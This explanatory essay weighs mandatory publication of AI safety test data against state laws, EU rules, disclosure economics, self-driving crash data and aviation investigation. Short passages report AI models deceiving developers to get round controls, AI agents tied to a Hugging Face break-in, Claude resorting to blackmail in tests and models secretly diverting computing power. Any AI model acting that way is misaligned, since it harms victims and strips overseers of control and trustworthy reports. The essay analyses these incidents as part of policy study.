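# Mandatory publication of safety testing data by competing AI companies

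## What safety testing data is, and how much of it must be published now

Companies that train large AI models test them for usefulness and safety before release. The safety tests check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it acts against the instructions of the people running it. The companies run most of these tests themselves, bring in outside specialists for some, and have mostly decided for themselves how much of the results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, usually release a new model with a long document, called a system card, that describes the tests and their results.

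Since 2025, several governments have made part of that practice a legal requirement. A more demanding proposal would require every frontier developer to publish its test plans, complete records of its test runs, and its results, so that outsiders and rival companies could check and use them. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold. The size of the change would depend on what the law already requires, and people who argue about "publishing safety data" often mean different documents.

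### Four kinds of document

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal break into a business's network. Before testing begins, its security team writes and fixes a test plan that states what the team will test, how, and which result would count as a failure. Larkfield's plan sets 40 break-in tasks on a closed practice network, with five attempts at each, an hour per attempt, and the model's safeguards switched off. The model solves a task if any of the five attempts succeeds. If it solves eight or more, it fails, and Larkfield will not release it without further protections.

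The first round takes 200 runs, and the model solves nine tasks. The team then finds that two of those nine were faulty because someone had left a password in a file. It drops both, cuts the time limit to half an hour to save money, and starts again. The model solves six tasks in the second round, which takes 190 runs. The team tries a third round with different instructions to the model, but abandons it after 30 runs. The test log is the record of all 420 runs, including the failed, repeated and abandoned ones.

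Larkfield then writes a results summary, the developer's own account of its test results, and puts it in the system card. Larkfield correctly reports that the model solved six of 38 tasks, below the threshold of eight. A reader who also had the plan would notice that it called for 40 tasks. A reader who had the log could work out that removing the two faulty tasks would by itself have lowered the first score to seven, one below the threshold, and that the shorter time limit may explain the rest of the drop. Whether this was selective reporting (publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones) or ordinary housekeeping is open to argument, since the faulty tasks really were faulty, but readers would need the log to argue either case.

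Four months after release, a gang uses the model to lock a hospital out of its patient records. Larkfield's account of the attack is an incident report, which describes harm or dangerous behaviour that has already occurred. If the attack had failed, it would have been a near-miss report, which describes an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Publishing any of these documents makes it available to everyone, including rivals, while reporting it gives it to a regulator, who may have to keep it secret. Either can be a legal duty, which carries a penalty, or a voluntary promise, which the company can drop. System cards began as voluntary publication. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary reporting, from which neither the public nor rivals learn anything. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order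 asks frontier developers to submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing them.

The debate also uses two terms from economics. Free-riding is benefiting from another firm's safety work without helping to pay for it, as a rival would if it copied Larkfield's 40 tasks instead of designing its own. A spillover is a benefit or loss that one firm's test results cause other firms, for instance when Larkfield's nine break-ins make customers nervous about every company's models.

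### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute aimed at frontier developers. The broadcaster CNA, in an explainer of 16 September 2026, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But if a company sees something alarming in its own tests, and there has been no data breach, loss to investors or harm to consumers, it may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

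California was the first state to act. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

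A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a standing description of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it would regard a model as dangerous. With each new model it releases, it must also publish a results summary, in the terms used above, which covers its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The framework is the closest thing in the statute to a test plan, but it describes the company's approach to all its models. The statute does not require the company to list the tests it will run on a particular model or to set beforehand what would count as failing each one. The company may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording of the statute apparently allows a developer to see an awkward result, raise the threshold,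 and publish the new threshold and its reasons afterwards.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its results when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to third parties. The company does not have to publish a summary for a model it uses only internally. For such models, a large developer sends a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps it confidential. The developer does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

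Incident reports also go to that office within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control of a model, if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Only this last case covers anything like a near miss. Larkfield's hospital attack, in which human criminals directed the model, would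 probably not fit any of these cases. The July 2026 break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents, would fit only the last, if any.

New York's law began as a different bill, but an amendment brought it close to California's, as Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it that December, and she signed the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires the same published summaries. New York frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer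 handles each risk topic, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. Under New York's law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office, funded by the large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving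 the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Results summaries must also be machine-readable.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The clause on transparency reports sets no later date, so it appears to apply from 2027. However, the results that a large developer must summarise come from assessments conducted under its framework. A company that already has a framework because California requires one will have results to summarise in 2027, but any other company would apparently have none.

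The European Union, by contrast, requires companies to disclose a good deal to the regulator and less to the public. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must evaluate their models, document the evaluations and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A code of practice gives more detail, but following it is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a provider may show compliance in other ways. The duties apply to models released on or after 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

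Two chapters of the code are relevant to test data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep up to date. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. Companies that sign up to the second chapter send the AI Office a full report on each model. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves a fair amount to judgment.

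| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
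| Test plan | None for individual models; general framework is public | Same, "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Description of evaluation methods, available to the AI Office |
| Test log | No duty to publish | No duty to publish; office may consider new publication rules | No duty to publish; auditor may inspect what it reasonably needs | No duty to publish; the Commission can request information |
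| Results summary | Public on release; summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence | Same | Same, machine-readable | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary (code) |
| Incident report | To the state, confidential, within 15 days | To the state, confidential, within 72 hours | To the state, confidential, within 72 hours | To the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

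California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as "large", with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The European maximum is at least 3% for a company of any size. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but summaries of the state laws tend to omit that the main penalty clause in all three states applies only to large developers.

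### Whether anyone outside sees a test log

Nothing in the three state statutes or the EU AI Act makes test logs public, and the state laws do not require developers to keep logs at all. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but that rule preserves only the summary, not records of the test runs behind it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of American state bills with rules elsewhere, found that governments repeatedly want developers' safety protocols made public, often in redacted form.

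Illinois comes closest to giving an independent reviewer access to test logs. Its auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These probably include the logs, since it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a summary of results is misleading without them. But the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. If the auditor's working papers reach a state agency, the Illinois Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The auditor's task is to judge whether the developer complied with the Act, which is narrower than judging whether its tests were good.

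Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act allows the new office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would serve safety and transparency, and mentions "sharing plans and protocols" as one possibility. The office could plausibly use this section to require developers to publish test plans without new legislation. It might also be able to require logs, though a developer would surely argue in court that such a large duty needs its own statute.

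### What the first year of SB 53 showed

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and others would check them. Critics thought the law kept the disclosure but dropped the checking. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group also quoted Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

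A year on, the most substantial review of the law is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It is more favourable than the critics, and describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and to empower government bodies to verify companies' claims. The critics seem to read the text more accurately on verification. SB 53 authorises the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review reports, but does not require an audit or give the office power to inspect a developer's test records. The law's whistleblower protection covers the employees who assess catastrophic risks, but it helps only if one of them decides to speak.

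The Carnegie paper acknowledges that work on verification is unfinished. It says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says good choices are still needed about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident information. These are rather basic matters to have open a year after enactment. One of the paper's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which gives the group unusual inside knowledge and some interest in how the law is judged.

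There is even less public evidence on incidents. From 1 January 2027, California must produce an anonymised, aggregated account of the critical incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent duty begins in 2028, and Illinois's first account is due by 2029.

### Bills in Congress and the companies' positions

The main federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. In the version that Lau and colleagues describe, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, a month of non-compliance could cost thirty times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

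The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license these organisations, and that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither account describes a duty to publish logs. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so its publication clause could become the only one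 in the country. SB 53 already states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. The elections of 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), dated 1 December, describes what Congress will do about AI as "as yet unclear". If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier developers, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any statute uncertain while one party holds Congress and the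 other holds the White House.

Other bills cover some of the same issues. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A different federal bill, which CNA mentions without naming, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. That would cover near misses that the state laws leave out, though reporting them to an agency would not make them public.

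The large developers do not oppose mandatory rules in principle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, and the framework Anthropic proposed that month combines published test summaries with an independent evaluator. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Amodei called on 12 September for slower development of AI capability, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump was skeptical, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy.

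The companies' support is worth something, but they already largely meet the duties they support. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law required it, and that the problem was developers whose reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Making a common practice mandatory requires little change from the firms that already follow it and binds the ones that do not. Publishing the log of every run would be new work for all of them, and their agreement to publish summaries is poor evidence of how they would respond to that requirement.

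### What a results summary can leave out

The state laws require summaries but do not specify what they must contain. A developer does not have to report the number of runs, the time allowed for each, or the changes it made between rounds. It also does not have to say which version of the model it tested, and one critique focuses on this omission.

After a model's basic training, developers add safeguards, or mitigations, such as training it to refuse certain requests and putting filters around it. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski, Gleave and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should test the model both with and without these safeguards and disclose both results, because either alone can mislead. Suppose Larkfield's model solves six break-in tasks with the safeguards off and none with them on. If the company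 publishes only the zero, nobody learns what a thief who stole the model, or a user who got past the filters, could do with it. If it publishes only the six, the ordinary product looks more dangerous than it is. With both numbers, a reader can see that the model's safety rests entirely on its safeguards and can then ask how easily someone could remove them.

Bowen and colleagues examined the disclosures of leading developers and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions, did not use standardised methods, and often published results too vague to guide policy. They propose that companies disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, a more cautious remedy than full publication. Companies would also use common evaluation methods and meet a minimum standard for what they tell the public.

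The laws passed since then have not closed these gaps. Under all three state statutes, a developer can comply by publishing a system card that contains the required summaries. None of the statutes requires results for both versions of a model or prescribes a testing method. A system card published in 2026 may well contain both sets of results, but only because the developer chose to include them.

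The remaining rule, in all three states, is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Larkfield's sentence about six tasks out of 38 would be a hard case under that ban because it is accurate but leaves out the first round. An attorney general could bring the case only if somebody suspected that there had been a first round. Nothing Larkfield has to publish would raise that suspicion, so a member of the test team would have to come forward or an auditor in Illinois would have to happen on it.

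## Why competing firms publish less than would benefit them all

A law requiring AI companies to publish their test results would be unnecessary if they had good commercial reasons to publish them anyway. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each offered such a reason in 1981, in an argument about products in general.

Suppose Larkfield has three rivals, and the four firms' models have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. Customers know these four scores, but only a model's maker knows which one it has. Customers will pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes, they treat every model as a 60, the average. The firm with 90 can charge more if it publishes its score, so it does. The other three now average 50, so the firm with 70 publishes too. The last two average 40, so the firm with 50 publishes, and customers can infer that the remaining firm has the 30. Economists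 call this process unraveling.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, finds that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. It lists eight assumptions behind the unraveling result, several of them strong. If unraveling does work, a legal duty to publish adds cost without giving customers new information.

Firms' behaviour also fits the theory poorly. Hotz and Xiao (2006) report in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that the American restaurant association strongly opposed a 1998 proposal to make restaurants in Los Angeles County display hygiene grades. Restaurants would have had little reason to object if diners already took silence as a sign of poor hygiene. Used-car dealers and hospitals fought similar rules. Once the grades were compulsory, diners' choices depended more on hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning,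 so diners had evidently not been treating a missing grade as a bad sign.

### Whether silence is bad news in AI

Customers can infer a bad score from a firm's silence only if they know the firm ran the safety test. Suppose they think each firm has a 50% chance of having run it, and that untested models are as safe on average as tested ones. A silent firm may then have a bad score or no score, and customers will value its model at about 53. The firms with scores of 50 and 30 therefore both do better by not publishing.

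California's SB 53 removes some of this doubt, since customers know that a large developer must have some results to summarise, but they still cannot tell how many tests or rounds of testing it ran. A test plan published beforehand would show them which results were missing, and to that extent a duty to publish plans would strengthen the 1981 argument.

Customers must also understand what they read and draw the right conclusion from what is missing. The theory assumes a single scale of quality, but Larkfield's model might do badly on safety tests for break-ins and well on those for biological weapons, and its rivals might have used different tests for both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about reviews by outside evaluators whom a developer hosts, suggests that a standard rating could help readers compare developers if the reviews are similar enough in scope and methods.

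Even a simple scale may not be enough to make firms disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Theory predicts that every sender except the one with the worst news will disclose, but the senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would react. A hospital that chooses an AI model every year or two gets little such feedback, and on catastrophic risks it may get none until a catastrophe happens.

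Customers have more reason to demand safety data about harms they would bear themselves. A hospital will care about a model that leaks patient records. It has less reason to pay for a lower chance of a catastrophe, because nearly all of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model. A commenter on the online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* compared this to companies caring too little about greenhouse gases. The essayist replied that the two kinds of failure overlap, because a model that secretly diverts computing power for its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse. That seems right for some tests, but the state laws are about catastrophic risk, where customers' own interests give a developer the weakest reason to publish.

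Finally, the disadvantages of publishing have to be small. If they are equivalent to losing 15 points for each firm in the example, the firms with 90 and 70 still publish, but the firm with 50 would end up with 35 and does better to stay silent and pass for a 40. For AI companies, publishing takes staff time and also carries risks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites misuse of published information and loss of trade secrets as reasons against full openness, and proposes four levels of disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details of how a developer stress-tests its safeguards could expose their weak points, although the same details let outside experts find and help fix them.

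Dranove and Jin explain that if cost is the only reason firms don't publish, forcing them to publish costs society more than the information is worth. The case for a mandate therefore has to rest on market failures, such as customers who misread a firm's silence or risks to people who are not part of the sale.

Even free disclosure can hurt a firm with a good product. In Hotz and Xiao's model, two firms sell products that differ in quality and in a feature that is a matter of taste. When customers learn that one product is good, they may become more willing to switch between it and its rival, which forces both firms to compete harder on price. Both may therefore prefer customers who know less. Cigarettes are a starker case. Any maker that published the long-term harm of its own brand, even a relatively mild one, would have put people off smoking altogether, so all of them kept quiet. An alarming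 AI test result could have the same effect, since customers who read that Larkfield's model can break into a network may reasonably suspect that every model of similar ability can too.

Large AI developers have published system cards voluntarily, which is some evidence for Grossman and Milgrom's argument. But the inconsistent reporting that troubled California's legislature suggests that the unraveling they described stopped partway.

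### Four firms and a test worth running

Customers are only one audience for a published result. Rivals read it too, and can use it without paying for it.

Suppose the same four firms could benefit from a new test that costs 10 to run. The result is worth 6 to each of them, for example because each can then close a gap in its safeguards. If Larkfield runs the test and keeps the result secret, it gains that 6 plus another 6 from its advantage over rivals that still have the gap. It gains 12 for a cost of 10, so it tests. If it must publish, its rivals also close the gap and the advantage disappears. Larkfield would then spend 10 to gain 6, so it does not test, although the published result would have been worth 24 to the four firms together.

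Now let each firm have a different test of this kind in mind, so that there are four possible tests.

| Arrangement | Number of tests | Gain to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Results stay secret | 4 | 2 at most |
| Firms must publish, and decide for themselves whether to test | 0 | 0 |
| Firms must publish, and all four test | 4 | 14 |
| Firms must publish, and one of the four skips its test | 3 | 8 for those that test, 18 for the one that does not |

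Every firm would rather be in the third row than the first or second. But a firm in the third row can raise its payoff from 14 to 18 by dropping its own test and reading the others'. Since all four firms can work this out, none of them tests and they all end up with nothing. The 2 in the first row is an upper limit because rivals have secrets too. If each firm's advantage comes entirely at its rivals' expense, the advantages cancel and each firm has spent 10 on a test worth 6.

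A duty to publish shares the results of tests that firms run, but it does not fund the tests. This is a problem only for tests that a firm would run solely to gain an advantage over its rivals. For those, a law would also have to require the test or make rivals share the cost, unless the firm had another motive, such as persuading customers. If a test were worth 11 to Larkfield apart from any such advantage, Larkfield would run it with or without the duty, and publication would give the other three firms a total benefit of 33 for free.

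The three American state laws resemble the second row of the table, since they leave most of the choice of tests to the developer. But the summaries they require give rivals little to use, so they probably discourage testing only slightly at present. A published log would be far more useful to rivals. Supporters of the proposal like logs because other firms could learn from them, but this also weakens a firm's reason to do the testing.

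### Other ways to live off a rival's caution

Test data is one of three things that a firm can take from a careful rival without paying. A competitor that read Larkfield's log would get 38 sound break-in tasks and a warning about the two with the stray password. Its own model might be better or worse at breaking into networks, so it would still have to run the tests itself, but it would save most of the cost of designing them.

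Firms can also free-ride on the experience of the first firm to release a model. When the gang used Larkfield's model against a hospital, every other developer could learn from the attack what criminals would try and prepare for it before releasing its own model. Keeping test results secret does little to prevent this, because victims and journalists see what a released model does. A firm that cared only about safety would want another firm to release first. But releasing first also wins customers, which presumably limits how long firms will wait.

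Third, competing firms share the public's trust. If three cautious firms persuade hospitals that AI models are safe to buy, a careless fourth can sell to the same hospitals without having helped to earn that trust, and one bad accident caused by its model could drive customers away from all four. Dranove and Jin note that industries sometimes set up disclosure or credentialing schemes that limit this kind of free-riding, though the schemes may also keep newcomers out.

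Publishing safety test data makes it easier for rivals to use that data, and has little effect on what firms learn from each other's releases. But it makes it harder for rivals to benefit from a careful firm's reputation, because customers can see which firms were careful. A firm that invests heavily in safety might therefore support a duty to publish results even while worrying about what its competitors will copy.

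### What self-driving car companies keep back

Companies that develop self-driving cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what regulators require. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video in 2023 to find out why. Half came from the conventional car industry and half from specialists in automated driving. The paper describes them all as company employees, though it lists one as a university professor. The interviews, each 50 to 90 minutes long, covered how people worked with safety data, what they thought about sharing it, and what they would like to change. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

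The interviewees knew about the usual obstacles to sharing data but considered them minor. Most already protected privacy by blurring faces, and existing tools could handle the volume of data. They also agreed that sharing would help. One described self-driving cars from many companies repeatedly collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area, which he thought made no economic sense.

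The companies held back because a rival could learn so much from the data. The choice of which events to record reveals how a company defines danger. One interviewee's team, for example, treated a person lying on the ground as a sign of a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. The format and labels give clues to the design of the company's machine-learning system, and some records come from prototypes it has never released. Records of failures also show where the cars are weak and can raise questions about who was legally to blame. Sharing was politically fraught even between departments of the same company.

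Crash data is valuable partly because it takes so much work to produce. Several interviewees thought that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it. Dangerous moments are not marked in a car's raw recordings, so staff have to define, find and label them. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to annotate data. The labelled examples can be used directly to train the next version of the software, so the company that has them first can fix the fault first.

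This is close to the secret test in the four-firm example, including the duplicated effort. The comparison is looser on market access. *On closed-door AI safety research* observes that self-driving companies must show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road. AI developers have faced no such barrier, so safety data has so far done much less to help them enter the market. Stricter AI rules could narrow that difference and give developers more reason to withhold their data.

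Sandhaus and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal contacts and studied only Western companies. The people who agreed to talk may well have been more open than their coworkers, and if so, the study understates the secrecy. Twelve interviews can show what reasons people give, but they are too few to show reliably how common each reason is across the industry.

The paper's main proposal is to separate the facts about a dangerous situation from the knowledge of how a company handles it. A company could describe a crash without handing over the video that would reveal its sensors and software. Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, reports two versions of this proposal. Companies could turn crashes into "exam questions" that every self-driving car has to pass, such as pedestrians coming from one side and vehicles from the other. A federal agency could also build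 a virtual city for testing and invite companies to add their own scenarios. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, suggests that companies would contribute because their own cars had probably already passed. That incentive would also fill the exam with situations the contributors' cars already handle and leave out those they still cannot.

Universities could act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for a particular safety purpose and publishing what others need to check the work. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share on those terms, since their companies would gain in reputation without exposing much to competitors. Companies could also use federated learning, in which several firms train a common model on their own data without showing it to each other. One interviewee's company is already developing this approach. The researchers also suggest incentive programmes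 to offset the cost of preparing the data, and tiered rules that would require companies to share essential safety knowledge but let them keep design insights to themselves.

AI developers could adopt each other's test questions most easily. Larkfield could give its rivals its break-in tasks without sharing the log of how its own model did on them. The rivals would be spared the work of designing the tasks, but neither they nor the public would learn anything about Larkfield's model.

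### Why an AI lab might hoard its safety work, or share it

Evidence about AI companies themselves is thinner. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects possible motives for withholding safety research, along with remarks from current and former staff, and describes itself as speculative in places. A lab may want to be known as the only safe one because corporate customers value that. It may also want to keep competitors from learning a safety method that makes its model more useful, or one that would help it comply with a future law before they can. A lab might also bury a method that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab does not use it.

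Bad press is another deterrent. Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, and one commenter on the essay complained that newspapers had vilified the one company open about such research. Others in the discussion attributed the coverage more to how Anthropic presented its findings. Either way, a rival that saw the headlines might well have decided to publish less.

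Many of the reasons for not publishing are mundane. Writing up research takes time, and some useful engineering is not novel enough for a paper. According to the essay, reasons like these probably explain most of what goes unpublished. Accounts from inside the labs, which date from 2025 or earlier, differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. A current OpenAI researcher said that most of its research on existential risk was published, while a former one recalled pushback against work that drew attention to such risks. Google DeepMind had reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that teams there were fairly free to decide what to publish and weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

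Labs also arguably gain by sharing their safety work. If one company's model fails to solve a customer's problem, a rival can easily show that its own model does, and the customer switches. If the model blackmails the customer, the rival will find it harder to prove that its own model never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. Each lab therefore loses when a competitor's model misbehaves, and has a reason to share whatever would prevent this while keeping secret the work that makes its models more capable.

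This theory fits some safety work better than others. Customers notice when a model refuses a harmless request, and they can compare rival models on this. Reducing such refusals therefore helps a lab sell its model, which gives it a strong reason to keep the method private. The argument for sharing is stronger for rare and serious failures, which customers cannot compare and which would damage the whole industry. Self-driving companies are some evidence against this argument, since they keep their crash data private even though they too would suffer from a loss of public confidence.

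Even on the hopeful view, labs would do too little safety work, because each pays for all of its research but gets only part of the benefit. The theory also concerns methods for making models safer, which a lab can share without embarrassment, whereas a log of failed tests on its own model could embarrass it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that developers will be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Even a lab that shares its methods generously may still have good commercial reasons to withhold those results.

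## What aviation accident investigation does, and how far it carries over

Anyone can read for free what investigators learned about almost any serious American air crash of recent decades, even though airlines and aircraft makers compete as hard as AI developers do and their failures embarrass them at least as much. People who want AI companies to publish safety data often cite this as proof that competitors can live with openness, but the openness covers only accidents. Near-miss reports circulate without names, and most data from testing new aircraft stays secret.

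### From the crash to the recommendation

Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board is separate from both the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and regulates airlines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, according to the NTSB's (2024) guidance for companies. This independence matters because the FAA's decisions may have contributed to an accident.

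After an accident, the airline must notify the board immediately and, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), file a written report within ten days. It must preserve the wreckage and the flight and maintenance records until the board takes them, and keep every internal memorandum about the accident until the board says otherwise. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of the aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The state laws, by comparison, do not require an AI developer to keep a test log.

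NTSB investigators can enter the site, subpoena witnesses, copy any relevant record and decide how to test the evidence. The board handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year (NTSB, *The Investigative Process*), so it needs help from outside organisations. It designates them as "parties" to the investigation, and they typically include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. Each party lends technical experts, who work under the board's direction. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not serve. The board can expel a party that withholds information, and a party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must hand over what it finds.

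Companies that are parties to an investigation see evidence early, and the board may show one party another's confidential data while trying to keep it from the public. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count this access among the reasons companies take part.

The investigators and party experts work in groups on subjects such as engines or weather. Each group's leader writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the board places it in a public file called the docket. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that parties take no part in the analysis that follows. They may propose their own findings of cause, which also go into the docket. A reader can therefore compare the manufacturer's explanation with the board's.

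In major cases the NTSB's five members debate the draft report at a public meeting and vote on the "probable cause", the board's official explanation of the accident. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. The international timetable calls for preliminary facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by the pilots' federation IFALPA. An investigating country that misses the 12-month deadline should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

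The board also issues recommendations, which are not binding. It asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, according to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to state in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, with a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. Since a 2024 amendment, the board has had to put recommendations and replies in a free online database, so if the department refuses a recommendation and a similar accident follows, anyone can read its reasons.

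### Prevention, blame and the courts

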